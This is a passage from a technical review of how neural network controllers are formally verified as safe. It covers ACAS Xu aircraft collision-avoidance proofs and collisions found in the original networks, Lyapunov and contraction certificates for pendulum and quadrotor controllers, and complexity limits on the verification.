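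Clavière and colleagues describe the cap as a trade-off between accuracy and speed but don't measure the loss of accuracy. Their distance between box centres also combines feet and radians without scaling, so heading barely affects it. Two boxes at the same position with opposite headings count as being as close as two boxes with the same heading about 3 feet apart. Joining the boxes with opposite headings gives a box that contains every heading in between.

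### What 90.3 per cent means

When the proof failed for a cell, the algorithm halved the cell's box in x, y and heading and tested the eight pieces, with at most two successive rounds of splitting. The analysis took about 12 days on two 12-core processors. Coverage was around 75 per cent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere.

The other 9.7 per cent, equal to about 19,300 of the original cells, is undetermined. Like the method used for the vehicle, Clavière and colleagues' method can prove a cell safe but not unsafe. They leave the search for real collisions to future work. They suggest that intruders from the sides create the most critical situations, but loose bounds in those directions would produce the same pattern.

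Some cells may also have failed because of the time limit. The algorithm declares a cell safe only if the intruder leaves the sensor circle within 20 seconds. An intruder 60 degrees to the left, on a course that differs from the ownship's by 45 degrees, approaches at about 500 feet per second and would need 32 seconds to cross the circle if neither aircraft turned. With straight flight, the intruder would take more than 20 seconds to leave in about 12 per cent of the starting states, and in all of these it starts off to one side. Turns change these times, so the calculation can't show which cells failed because of the limit.

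Coverage also depends on which encounters go into the total. In about 30 per cent of the starting states, the intruder is already dropping back because the ownship is faster. Only about 3 per cent of the starting states would lead to a collision if both aircraft flew straight on, so an ownship with no avoidance system would avoid a collision from about 97 per cent of them. The 90.3 per cent coverage therefore doesn't show how much the networks help. From the starting states it covers, under the model's assumptions, the networks neither fail to prevent a collision nor cause one. The percentage is approximate because some pieces of a split box contain no point of the circle but are still counted.

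The map of valid cells is useful regardless of the total. Clavière and colleagues propose a monitor that uses it to switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a cell without a proof.

### Later proofs

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had already proved closed-loop safety for two simpler, open-source relatives of this system, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Clavière and colleagues object that this method checks only separate instants. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) comes closer to a safety margin because it examines how much uncertainty in the dynamics a closed loop can have before the safety guarantee is lost.

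Tighter sets gave better results for the ACAS Xu networks themselves. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets, whose sides can slant, unlike those of a box, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. With the same five networks, they proved all ten of their scenarios safe, including seven in which the intruder approaches from the side. This suggests that loose bounds caused at least part of the earlier gap. The comparison is imperfect, though, because their controller updates every two seconds and the ten scenarios cover only some of the possible encounters.

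Clavière's method became a tool named SAMBA. *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two other tools on 225 problems from ACAS Xu, a pole balanced on a cart and a vertical avoidance system. At least one tool solved 97.3 per cent of them. On the vertical system, the star-set tool NNV did better than SAMBA because its tighter sets permitted fewer advisories and so fewer branches. NNV spent 95 per cent of its time on the motion and 5 per cent on the networks.

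Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, also alternate between a network verifier and a motion analyser, but they learn the motion's sensitivity from simulations, which makes that part of the guarantee only probabilistic. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed a method for proving neural controllers safe over unbounded time, whereas Clavière and colleagues cover only 20 seconds.

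### Collisions in the original networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove safety over the full operating range but found collisions, usually in less than a minute. Their encounters start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. As in the 2020 analysis, they assume that the intruder flies straight and the sensors are perfect.

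Bak and Tran search backwards from the collisions. First they change the controller so that it rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before it runs a network. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, so the analysis can run them instead of bounding their outputs. For each small set of collision states, the algorithm computes the states one second earlier, keeps those where the networks would issue the required advisory, and repeats. If no earlier states remain for any set, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, they replay it on the original networks without rounding.

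In one of the collisions found, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and has already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The controller then orders right turns for almost a minute, which bring the two aircraft within 254 feet of each other. They would not have collided without these turns. In another, the controller orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way.

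These results refute safety over the full operating range. They do not contradict the findings for the cells found valid in 2020, which assume fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second and a first detection at 8,000 feet. They also do not show that any undetermined cell contains a collision.

Random simulation would have found some of these failures, but rarely. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. When the time to loss of vertical separation also varied, they found about one collision in every 14 batches.

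Checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes produced a proof for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof holds for the rounded controller but not for the original networks. It also tests for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision circle between tests.

### Storing the networks' mistakes

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for tools that analyse a network alone. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes ten properties of these networks, each about the outputs for a given range of inputs. A network can satisfy all ten and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because the properties don't account for how the aircraft moves.

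More recent work on certification changes the controller. A Safety Net pairs a network with a small table of the inputs where its output differs from that of the original lookup table, and the controller checks the small table first. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes. Verification tools confirmed agreement on about 95 per cent of that part, and the controller used the stored entries for the rest. Clavière's thesis includes work on a similar hybrid, according to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023).

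Christensen and colleagues build Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS by checking the networks at every point of a grid. This guarantees the table's output at the grid points, whereas the earlier box method also covered the states between them. Their best networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the table, but this average can hide where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) finds that the networks are least reliable where the table advises a turn. A Safety Net corrects those errors but reproduces any mistakes in the table itself, so showing that no collisions occur still requires a closed-loop proof.

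## A neural pendulum controller with an uncertain plant gain

The collision-avoidance proofs cover many starting positions but only one model of the aircraft. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) adds an uncertain plant parameter. A motor at the pivot balances a pendulum upright and may deliver anything from 75 to 125 per cent of the torque that a neural network commands.

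The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of half a metre. Its motion follows

θ″ = (g/ℓ) sin θ − (μ/mℓ²) θ′ + torque/(mℓ²),

where θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, ℓ the length and μ the friction coefficient. The largest torque the controller can command is 0.75 newton-metres, only 2 per cent more than gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The network is small, with eight ReLU neurons and 96 trainable numbers, compared with 10,802 for the vehicle's network. It also has two internal numbers that it carries from one time step to the next, so the closed loop has four states.

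### An energy-like quantity that must fall

The vehicle and aircraft studies followed sets of states through time, and overestimation built up. This can be avoided with a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after every time step, like the energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl. Proving one inequality, that V decreases over a single time step from every state in a region, replaces the simulation.

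The plant is x′ = x + gu, with an uncertain gain g between 0.75 and 1.25, and the controller is u = −2x. One Euler step of 0.1 seconds turns x into (1.1 − 0.2g)x, which lies between 0.85x and 0.95x. Each step therefore multiplies V = x² by at most 0.95² = 0.9025, so x tends to zero for every gain in the range.

The certificate uses a sublevel set, which contains all states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some level ρ. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave it as long as V keeps falling. Showing that V falls throughout a box isn't enough, because a trajectory can lower V and still leave the box.

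A storage function V generalizes a Lyapunov function to allow for disturbances. V may rise, but by no more than a supply rate calculated from the disturbance d and an output e. With the supply rate γ²|d|² − |e|², summing the inequality over a run shows that the output's overall size is at most γ times the disturbance's, apart from a term for the starting state. If the supply rate is zero, V cannot rise.

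Junnarkar and colleagues use

V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a·tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))),

where P is a positive definite matrix, ψ is a second neural network and a is a fixed number below 1. The first factor is a bowl with elliptical contours, and the second bends the contours. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so only the fall remains to be proved.

### The gain as one more input

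If the controller commands a torque v, the motor delivers v + w, where w is an unknown error of magnitude at most 0.25|v|. Because the range of w depends on v, w and the states together don't range over a box. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore write w = 0.25·z·v, with z in [−1, 1]. The delivered torque is then (1 + 0.25z)v, which is 75 per cent of the command at z = −1 and 125 per cent at z = 1. The inequality now has five inputs (the four states and z), and a proof for all z in [−1, 1] covers every plant gain within 25 per cent of nominal.

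The proof also covers gains that vary over time, as the vehicle's proof does when the steering gain is treated as a disturbance. The motor may be nonlinear as long as its error stays within a quarter of the command. Because a single V has to work for all these cases, the certified region can be smaller than it would be for constant gains.

*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a sensor measures the uncertain parameter during operation and that the parameter's rate of change has known limits. Both the controller and V depend on the parameter, which gives V more freedom, but the paper evaluates the result only empirically. Training can stop while up to 1 per cent of the tested points still violate the condition.

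### Branch-and-bound with a neural network verifier

The inequality to prove combines the controller, one step of the plant and two evaluations of V. Junnarkar and colleagues check it with α,β-CROWN, a program that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It accepts functions built from networks, products, sines and other common operations, and tries to prove that such a function F is positive on a whole box:

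1. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points, and stops if it finds one.
2. It uses bound propagation on the whole expression to find a linear function that lies below F. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts, until every part passes, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

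This is branch-and-prune with a tighter inclusion function, and a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program can cut the longest side, as SIVIA does, but Li and colleagues often prefer to cut the side with the largest product of width and slope, taking the slope from the linear bound. The α in the name refers to adjustable slopes. When a ReLU neuron's input can have either sign, any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound, and the program searches for the slopes that give the tightest result. The β refers to an optional technique that splits on the sign of a neuron's input instead of splitting the box.

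A sublevel set is not a box, so the program encloses it in one and checks that, at every point x in the box, either V(x) is above ρ or V decreases. The same method works for other certificates, such as contraction.

The program returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Verified" corresponds to valid, and "unknown" to undetermined. "Falsified" is weaker than invalid, because the program needs only one violating point to return it.

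At the equilibrium, V is zero before and after the step and can't strictly fall, so Junnarkar and colleagues exclude a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin. The inequality outside the ball guarantees that trajectories reach it, but not that they settle exactly at the upright position.

### Training against counterexamples

Training begins with a controller and a quadratic V from an older design method based on matrix inequalities. Each round then has these steps:

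1. Draw random states and values of z from a box, and use gradient descent to find points where the inequality fails most badly. Keep the worst ones for later rounds.
2. Adjust the weights of the controller and V to reduce the violations. An extra penalty lowers V at chosen states around the edge of the first certified set, which encourages the set to grow.
3. If the search has found no violation for several rounds, simulate trajectories from a larger box and extend the training box to include the ones that converge.

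Training ends when the box stops growing. It doesn't prove anything, because gradient descent can miss a violation. With the weights fixed, a bisection search then finds the largest level ρ that α,β-CROWN can certify, trying a higher level after each success and a lower one after each failure.

A level can fail because the search finds a state and a gain at which V violates the inequality. This refutes V at that level but not the controller, because the trajectory from that state may still settle, and a different V might prove that it does. A level can also fail because the verifier runs out of time, in which case it is unknown whether the inequality holds there. Neither outcome shows that the pendulum falls over, which would require a proof about the trajectory itself.

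### The certified regions

Junnarkar and colleagues ran two experiments. In the disturbance experiment, the plant gain is known exactly, but an unknown torque of up to 0.075 newton-metres acts on the pendulum. In the other experiment, the gain varies by up to 25 per cent, and there is no disturbance. The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle (radians) and angular speed (radians per second), and the total computing times in minutes.

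| Method | Disturbance: area | Time | Uncertain gain: area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| V retrained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| V and controller trained together | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

For scale, a rectangle from −1 to 1 radian and −2 to 2 radians per second has an area of 8. The abstract's "up to 78×" is the ratio of 12.5 to 0.16, so it refers to the disturbance experiment. The improvement for the uncertain gain is about tenfold.

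Most of the improvement comes from switching from matrix inequalities to α,β-CROWN, which enlarges the area 7.6-fold for the uncertain gain with the same controller and the same V. Retraining V adds 17 per cent to that, and training the controller along with V adds another 14 per cent. The baseline could also be stronger, since it keeps the V that came with the initial controller instead of searching for one that gives a larger region.

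Loose bounds reduce the certified area only slightly here. In the disturbance experiment, the certified set had an area of 12.5 after training, compared with 13.1 for the set in which the search found no counterexamples. Before training, both areas were 8.2.

Part of the difference between the experiments comes from the motor's physical limits. At 75 per cent gain, the motor delivers at most 0.56 newton-metres, too little to lift a pendulum that is at rest more than about 50 degrees from upright. At full gain with the worst disturbance, the limit is about 67 degrees. No certificate can remove these limits, although a pendulum already swinging upwards can recover from larger angles.

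The requirement in the disturbance experiment is also loose. It sets γ to 100, which allows a root-mean-square state (angle and speed combined) of 7.5 when the disturbance is held at its limit.

### States, gains and models that the guarantee covers

For the uncertain gain, the guarantee applies to starting states in a four-dimensional sublevel set, and 8.1 is the area of this set's projection onto the pendulum's angle and speed. The projection includes an angle and speed if at least one setting of the controller's two internal state variables puts the full state inside the set. If the controller always starts with both variables at zero, the guaranteed region of angles and speeds may be smaller than the projection but not larger.

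The guarantee covers errors in delivered torque of up to a quarter of the current command, but not every error in the model. It does not cover extra mass, which weakens the effects of both torque and friction, because the certificate varies only the torque. A motor that responds late can also fall outside the guarantee because its torque error may exceed the limit, for instance when the command passes through zero.

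Junnarkar and colleagues fix the gain range and make the region of states as large as they can. In the terms of the first section, each state in that region has a margin of at least 1 when the half-width is 25 per cent. To find how far the margin exceeds 1, one could instead fix the set of starting states and bisect on the gain range.

The inequality falls short of a proof for the physical pendulum because it describes an Euler step of 0.01 seconds, and no bound on the truncation error connects that step to the differential equation. Li and colleagues describe a continuous-time version that bounds the derivative of V along trajectories and needs no time step.

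The other gap is in the box meant to contain the sublevel set. Junnarkar and colleagues find the box by sampling points in the set and adding a small margin, so part of the set could lie outside the box and go unchecked. This is easy to fix. In the gain experiment, V is never less than 0.75·xᵀPx, so the set lies inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ ρ/0.75, and a formula gives that ellipsoid's exact bounding box.

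### Rounding

Li and colleagues call the α,β-CROWN bounds sound, and their theorem is correct for exact arithmetic, but they don't discuss rounding. The bounds are computed with standard PyTorch tensor operations, which round to the nearest floating-point number, whereas interval software rounds outward. A computed lower bound can therefore be slightly too high, and the program could in principle pass a box it should reject.

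Rounding error matters most near the equilibrium, where V changes by tiny amounts. It helps to exclude a ball around the equilibrium from the check and to require each bound to clear zero by more than the possible rounding error. A tolerance that accepts small violations makes the problem worse. One code example in the tutorial requires V to fall by 10 per cent per step but lets it exceed that target by up to 0.000001, so it guarantees a fall only where V is above 0.00001.

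Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) use a stricter check in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*. They run branch-and-bound with intervals and outward rounding, then lower the certified level by 1 per cent. Even so, they call the result "verified, not proved", because it relies on the accuracy of the mathematical library that computes functions such as sines.

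The strictly checked region covers only 6.4 per cent of the simulated region of attraction (the states from which simulated runs converge) for a unicycle following a circle, 1.1 per cent for a unicycle on a sine curve, and almost nothing for a planar quadrotor. This region is a sublevel set of a simple quadratic function. When Malik and colleagues test the same function only on samples, it covers 8.3, 2.1 and 0.0 per cent, so rounding does not explain the low coverage. A learned function, also tested on samples, raises the coverage to 72.0, 83.4 and 19.1 per cent, but most of that extra area has only statistical support and no certificate.

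Another safeguard is to check the finished certificate with a second program. The verification procedure for uncertain plants in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) works with either α,β-CROWN or dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers.

### Training on the bounds

Counterexample training corrects V at individual points, but the verifier needs bounds over whole boxes. A network can satisfy the inequality everywhere and still have bounds too loose to prove it quickly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds directly. They divide the region of interest into boxes and bound the worst violation in each. Because these bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, they can use gradient descent to push them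 to zero or below.

After each sweep through the boxes, the algorithm halves every box that has not yet passed, choosing the side whose split reduces the training loss most. The hardest parts of the region end up with the smallest boxes. When training ends, α,β-CROWN starts from these boxes instead of splitting the whole region again.

The table compares this with the best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples. Region sizes are in each plant's own units, so they can be compared only within a row.

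| Plant | States | Verification time, earlier → new | Certified region, earlier → new | Boxes visited, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s → 2.2 s | 187 → 458 | 14,196 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h → 49 s | 3.29 → 54.4 | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor with state estimation | 8 | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 billion |

Reusing the training boxes was essential in the last case, where verification from scratch did not finish in 12 hours. Training took 11 minutes for the pendulum and up to two hours for the quadrotors. The new regions fill about 80 per cent of the region of interest for the pendulum, 1 per cent for the six-state quadrotor and 0.1 per cent for the eight-state one, even though the eight-state region is 164 times as large as the earlier region for that system.

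This pendulum has the same torque limit relative to gravity as the one with the uncertain gain, yet its certified area is 458 instead of 8.1. The difference is only weak evidence about the training methods, because Shi and colleagues solve an easier problem. They assume an exactly known plant without disturbances, so the motor can always just overcome gravity, and their controller sees the full state and has no memory. Because the plant is assumed to be known exactly, their results certify no parameter margin. Adding z as another dimension of each box would provide one but increase the number of boxes.

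### Certificates without splitting

The matrix inequalities in the baseline need no boxes at all. They rely on quadratic constraints, which describe a nonlinear function by an inequality that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. A ReLU neuron's output w, for example, lies between 0 and its input v, so w(v − w) ≥ 0. With V = xᵀPx, an optimiser looks for a matrix P and non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one for each neuron, such that

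V(x) − V(next x) − Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) > 0

for all values of x and w except zero. Since the sum is never negative for the real network, V must fall. For a linear plant the left side is a quadratic form, so the condition concerns a single matrix, and a solver can often settle it in seconds.

However, every other function between 0 and v satisfies the same constraint, so the certificate has to cover those functions too. In the pendulum study, the baseline also uses similarly loose constraints to describe the sine and the torque limit, whereas α,β-CROWN bounds the actual functions.

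*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) builds a disk margin into the controller. This margin lets the plant's gain and phase (the timing of its response to oscillations) change together, because a loop that tolerates large changes in either one alone can still lose stability after a tiny change in both. The uncertain factor is (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is any complex number with magnitude less than α. With α = 0.353, the factor covers gains from 0.70 to 1.43 and phase shifts of up to 20 degrees.

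Training alternates between a reinforcement-learning step, which improves the controller's reward, and a check of the matrix inequality. If the check fails, an optimiser replaces the controller with a nearby one that passes. The gain range is wider than the pendulum's 25 per cent, and the guarantee holds from every starting state. However, the method in this form needs a linear plant.

The example is a flexible rod on a cart. Unconstrained networks reached a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin about 1,500. The certificate applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod and an unlimited actuator, while the training simulations used the flexible rod and capped the force at 20 newtons.

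Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, treat linear plants in which every matrix entry has its own interval. They first require a single Lyapunov function V to decrease at all corners of the parameter box. Because the condition on a shared V is linear in the matrix entries, it holds everywhere in the box if it holds at the corners. This rules out the failure in Ackermann's example, where all four corners were stable but the middle was not.

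The number of corners can reach 2 to the power n(n + m) for n states and m inputs. Zhang and Xu avoid listing the corners by adding terms to the matrix inequality that account for the width of each interval. They tested both methods on carts joined by springs and dampers whose coefficients are uncertain by 5 per cent. For three carts, the corner method took 673 seconds. The fastest of the new conditions took 0.17 seconds, and its certified region was less than 1 per cent smaller. For four carts, the corner method did not finish in three hours, and the new condition took 0.32 seconds.

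Their other example is a linearised pendulum whose length is uncertain by 2 per cent, with a certified area of 1.56. The length appears in three coefficients of the model, but the interval matrix lets them vary separately, so the certificate must also cover combinations of coefficients that no real pendulum has, as in the dependency problem.

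## A ten-state quadrotor and the cost of dimension

Verifying the eight-state quadrotor in the previous section took 2.7 billion boxes, even though the network had been trained to make verification easier. The count is so high because each added dimension multiplies it. Splitting each axis into ten pieces gives 10^d boxes in d dimensions, which is 100 boxes in two dimensions, a million in six and ten billion in ten.

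Branch-and-prune visits fewer boxes than that, but it still has to cover the boundary between passing and failing values with small boxes. A smooth boundary runs through roughly 10^(d−1) of the 10^d cells, which is about a billion in ten dimensions. Halving the width of the boundary boxes doubles their number in two dimensions and multiplies it by 512 in ten.

If the algorithm treats k uncertain parameters as extra axes alongside n states, it works in n + k dimensions. Dividing each of three parameters into ten intervals then makes the computation 1,000 times as large. Random sampling avoids this growth but does not prove that the safety margin holds across the whole range.

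In March 2026, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov certified a neural controller for a ten-state quadrotor using only 100 boxes (*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*).

### Worst-case hardness

Complexity theory limits how far any method can reduce this growth. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (Horáček, Hladík and Černý, 2016) surveys results for interval matrices, in which each entry has its own interval. Deciding whether every matrix in such a family is stable is coNP-hard, even when only the last row and column contain intervals, so no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the matrix's size unless P = NP. Kharitonov's theorem gives a fast exact test for polynomials whose coefficients vary independently, but *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*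 (2012) points out that the hardness result rules out a similar test for matrices.

Neural networks are no easier to verify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking an upper bound on a ReLU network's output is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Such a network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each, so one exact method checks the pieces one by one. A hidden layer of 32 neurons makes at most 529 pieces with two inputs, but up to 108 million with ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do much better than this enumeration in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The paper also shows that the problem is hard even with a single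 input if the number of layers can grow without limit.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little noise to the weights does not make every hard network easy to verify, so the difficulty does not always depend on weights that line up exactly. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048. Under another standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all such networks.

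These theorems concern algorithms that must answer every instance correctly, whereas an interval method may return "undetermined". None of them shows that a particular controller is hard to verify. Soltanalian adds that the noise result does not predict running times for trained networks and does not rule out fast algorithms when the input dimension is fixed, the architecture is special or training has produced large margins. Froese and colleagues suggest training networks to be easy to verify.

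Quick tests are also enough for many interval matrices. In one test that Horáček and colleagues list, every symmetric matrix in the family is positive definite if the smallest eigenvalue of the midpoint matrix exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of half-widths. Suppose a ten-by-ten midpoint matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of 2, and every entry may vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. The matrix of half-widths then has a largest eigenvalue of 1, which is less than 2, so two eigenvalue computations prove that the whole family is positive definite.

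### Contraction

The pendulum certificate in the previous section showed that the state approaches one equilibrium. A quadrotor usually has to follow a moving target, so it is more useful to show that the closed loop contracts, meaning that all trajectories approach one another at least as fast as e^(−ct) for some rate c > 0. If the planned flight is a trajectory of the closed loop, every other trajectory converges to it.

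Contraction is easy to check in one dimension. In the loop x′ = −x from the vehicle section, for example, the gap between any two trajectories shrinks like e^(−t).

With more states, the ordinary distance between two trajectories can grow for a while even in a stable loop. Take x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂. If two trajectories differ by the same small amount in both states, the x₁ gap widens at first. But if we measure the squared distance as (gap in x₁)² + 16 × (gap in x₂)², it falls from the start. Proving contraction therefore involves finding a suitable measure of distance, called a metric.

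A metric is a positive definite matrix M(x), which may vary with the state. The squared length of a small gap δ is δᵀMδ. If J is the matrix of slopes of the closed loop, the gap changes at the rate Jδ, and differentiating δᵀMδ gives the condition for contraction at rate c:

S = MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM has no positive eigenvalue,

where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. The condition has to hold at every state in the region. Earlier training methods tested it at sampled states and relied on a bound on how fast S can change in between, which takes far too many samples in ten dimensions.

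### Two formulas for one condition

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov let one network compute the controller and another compute a matrix Θ(x), and set M = ΘᵀΘ + aI with a > 0, which makes M positive definite whatever the weights are. They could have bounded S with interval methods directly. But S is symmetric, so each product appears in it twice, and the dependency problem loosens the bounds. They therefore bound a different matrix, written here for a = 0:

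G = Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)).

Since S = G + Gᵀ, the two matrices give the same condition. They differ only in the order of calculation, because G combines Θ̇ with ΘJ before multiplying by Θᵀ.

Their one-state example shows how much this matters. Let Θ lie in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], with c = 0.5.

| Step for S | Range | Step for 2G | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θ²J, twice | [−2, 2] | J + c | [−0.5, 1.5] |
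| ΘΘ̇, twice | [−4, −1.5] | Θ(J + c) | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| 2cΘ² | [0.25, 1] | Θ̇ + Θ(J + c) | [−2.5, 0] |
| Sum | [−5.75, 1.5] | 2Θ times that | [−5, 0] |

Contraction requires a result of zero or less, so only the second calculation proves it. Its range, [−5, 0], is also exact. Splitting the box would not be enough for the first formula to prove contraction, because the true maximum is exactly zero, at Θ = 1, Θ̇ = −1.5 and J = 1. On a box at that corner with Θ in [1 − h, 1], the first formula still gives an upper bound of at least 3h.

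An older form of the contraction condition would also avoid the repeated products, but it contains the inverse of Θ, which is hard to bound tightly, whereas computing G requires only the transpose.

### Checking a whole interval matrix

For each box of states, bound propagation gives an interval for every entry of G. The remaining task is to prove that vᵀAv ≤ 0 for every matrix A within these intervals and every vector v. The largest value of vᵀAv over unit vectors is a convex function of A, so it is enough to check the corners, where each entry is at one end of its interval. An n-by-n matrix has n² entries, so there are 2^(n²) corners, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 10.

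A theorem that Jiří Rohn published in 1994 reduces the number of matrices to check to 2ⁿ. For a fixed v, the worst matrix has entry (i, j) at the upper end of its interval when vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and at the lower end when the signs differ. The worst matrix therefore depends only on the signs of v, which have 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for n = 10. Reversing all the signs gives the same matrix, so 512 matrices are enough.

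The number of corners still doubles with every state, which is expected because the same test for symmetric interval matrices is coNP-hard. A plant with 24 states, like the six-vehicle platoon, would require checking 16.8 million corners per box, or 8.4 million without the duplicates.

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, had used a test that needs less computation, with a single matrix per box. It takes the upper end of each diagonal entry and the largest absolute value of every other entry, and checks that the resulting matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The test is sound, but it can reject a matrix that should pass, even when the intervals have no width. For example, the three-by-three matrix whose entries are all −1 has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0, so it should pass. The test makes the off-diagonal entries positive, which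 gives an eigenvalue of 1, so the matrix fails, and smaller boxes can't help. In ten dimensions, the spurious eigenvalue is 8.

### One hundred boxes for ten states

The quadrotor's state consists of three position coordinates, three velocities, the thrust τ divided by the mass, and three angles: roll φ, pitch θ and yaw ψ. The controller sets the rates of change of the thrust and the angles. The accelerations are

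- pₓ″ = −τ sin θ
- p_y″ = τ cos θ sin φ
- p_z″ = g − τ cos θ cos φ,

with the third coordinate pointing down.

Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The controller network outputs a 4-by-11 matrix of gains, which multiplies the ten states and a constant. The other network outputs the 55 entries of an upper triangular matrix Θ. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov set the contraction rate to c = 0.1 per second and require the eigenvalues of M to lie between 1 and 50.

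Along each spatial axis, the certified region covers positions within 10 metres of the origin and velocities up to 5 metres per second. It also covers thrust between two thirds and four thirds of gravity, roll and pitch within 22.5 degrees, and yaw within 90 degrees. Dividing the roll and pitch ranges into ten pieces each and leaving the other eight state variables whole gives the 100 boxes.

Training works directly on the computed bounds:

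1. Use CROWN, the linear bound propagation from the vehicle study, to enclose G and M on each box.
2. Find the worst corner of each enclosure.
3. Add up the amounts by which the worst corners violate the contraction condition or the upper limit on M.
4. Adjust the weights of both networks to reduce this sum.

When the sum reaches zero, the bounds prove the condition on every box, so no separate verification is needed. Training starts on a small region and enlarges it by a hundredth of its final size after each success until it covers the full region. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds, including 62 seconds to compile the code, on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

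Each training step involves 102,400 corner checks for the contraction condition and another 102,400 for the limit on M, and takes about 0.06 seconds. Splitting each of the ten axes into ten pieces would make ten billion boxes. At the same speed, a single training step would take about two months.

Three choices made the small number of boxes possible. Training pushed the networks towards weights that give tight bounds, much as the certified training for Lyapunov functions did. Rewriting S as G removed overestimation that would have required more splitting. The splits were made along the two axes where they presumably helped most. The study does not report runs that leave out one of these choices, so how much each contributed is unknown.

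The study also gives no reason for choosing roll and pitch, but the equations suggest one. Only three of the ten states (thrust, roll and pitch) enter the quadrotor's equations nonlinearly. The plant's slopes are the same at every position, velocity and yaw angle, so splitting those axes would tighten only the bounds on the two networks. Training can also tighten those bounds by making the networks' outputs vary little along these axes. A plant in which all ten states interact nonlinearly would probably need splits along more axes, and therefore more boxes.

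Davydov's earlier study, which trained a controller for a two-state pendulum, initially split every axis into 16 pieces, making 256 boxes. It certified angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The same split across the quadrotor's ten axes would make about 1.1 trillion boxes. When a box failed a test, the study's method halved it along every axis at once, which would produce 1,024 parts each time for the quadrotor.

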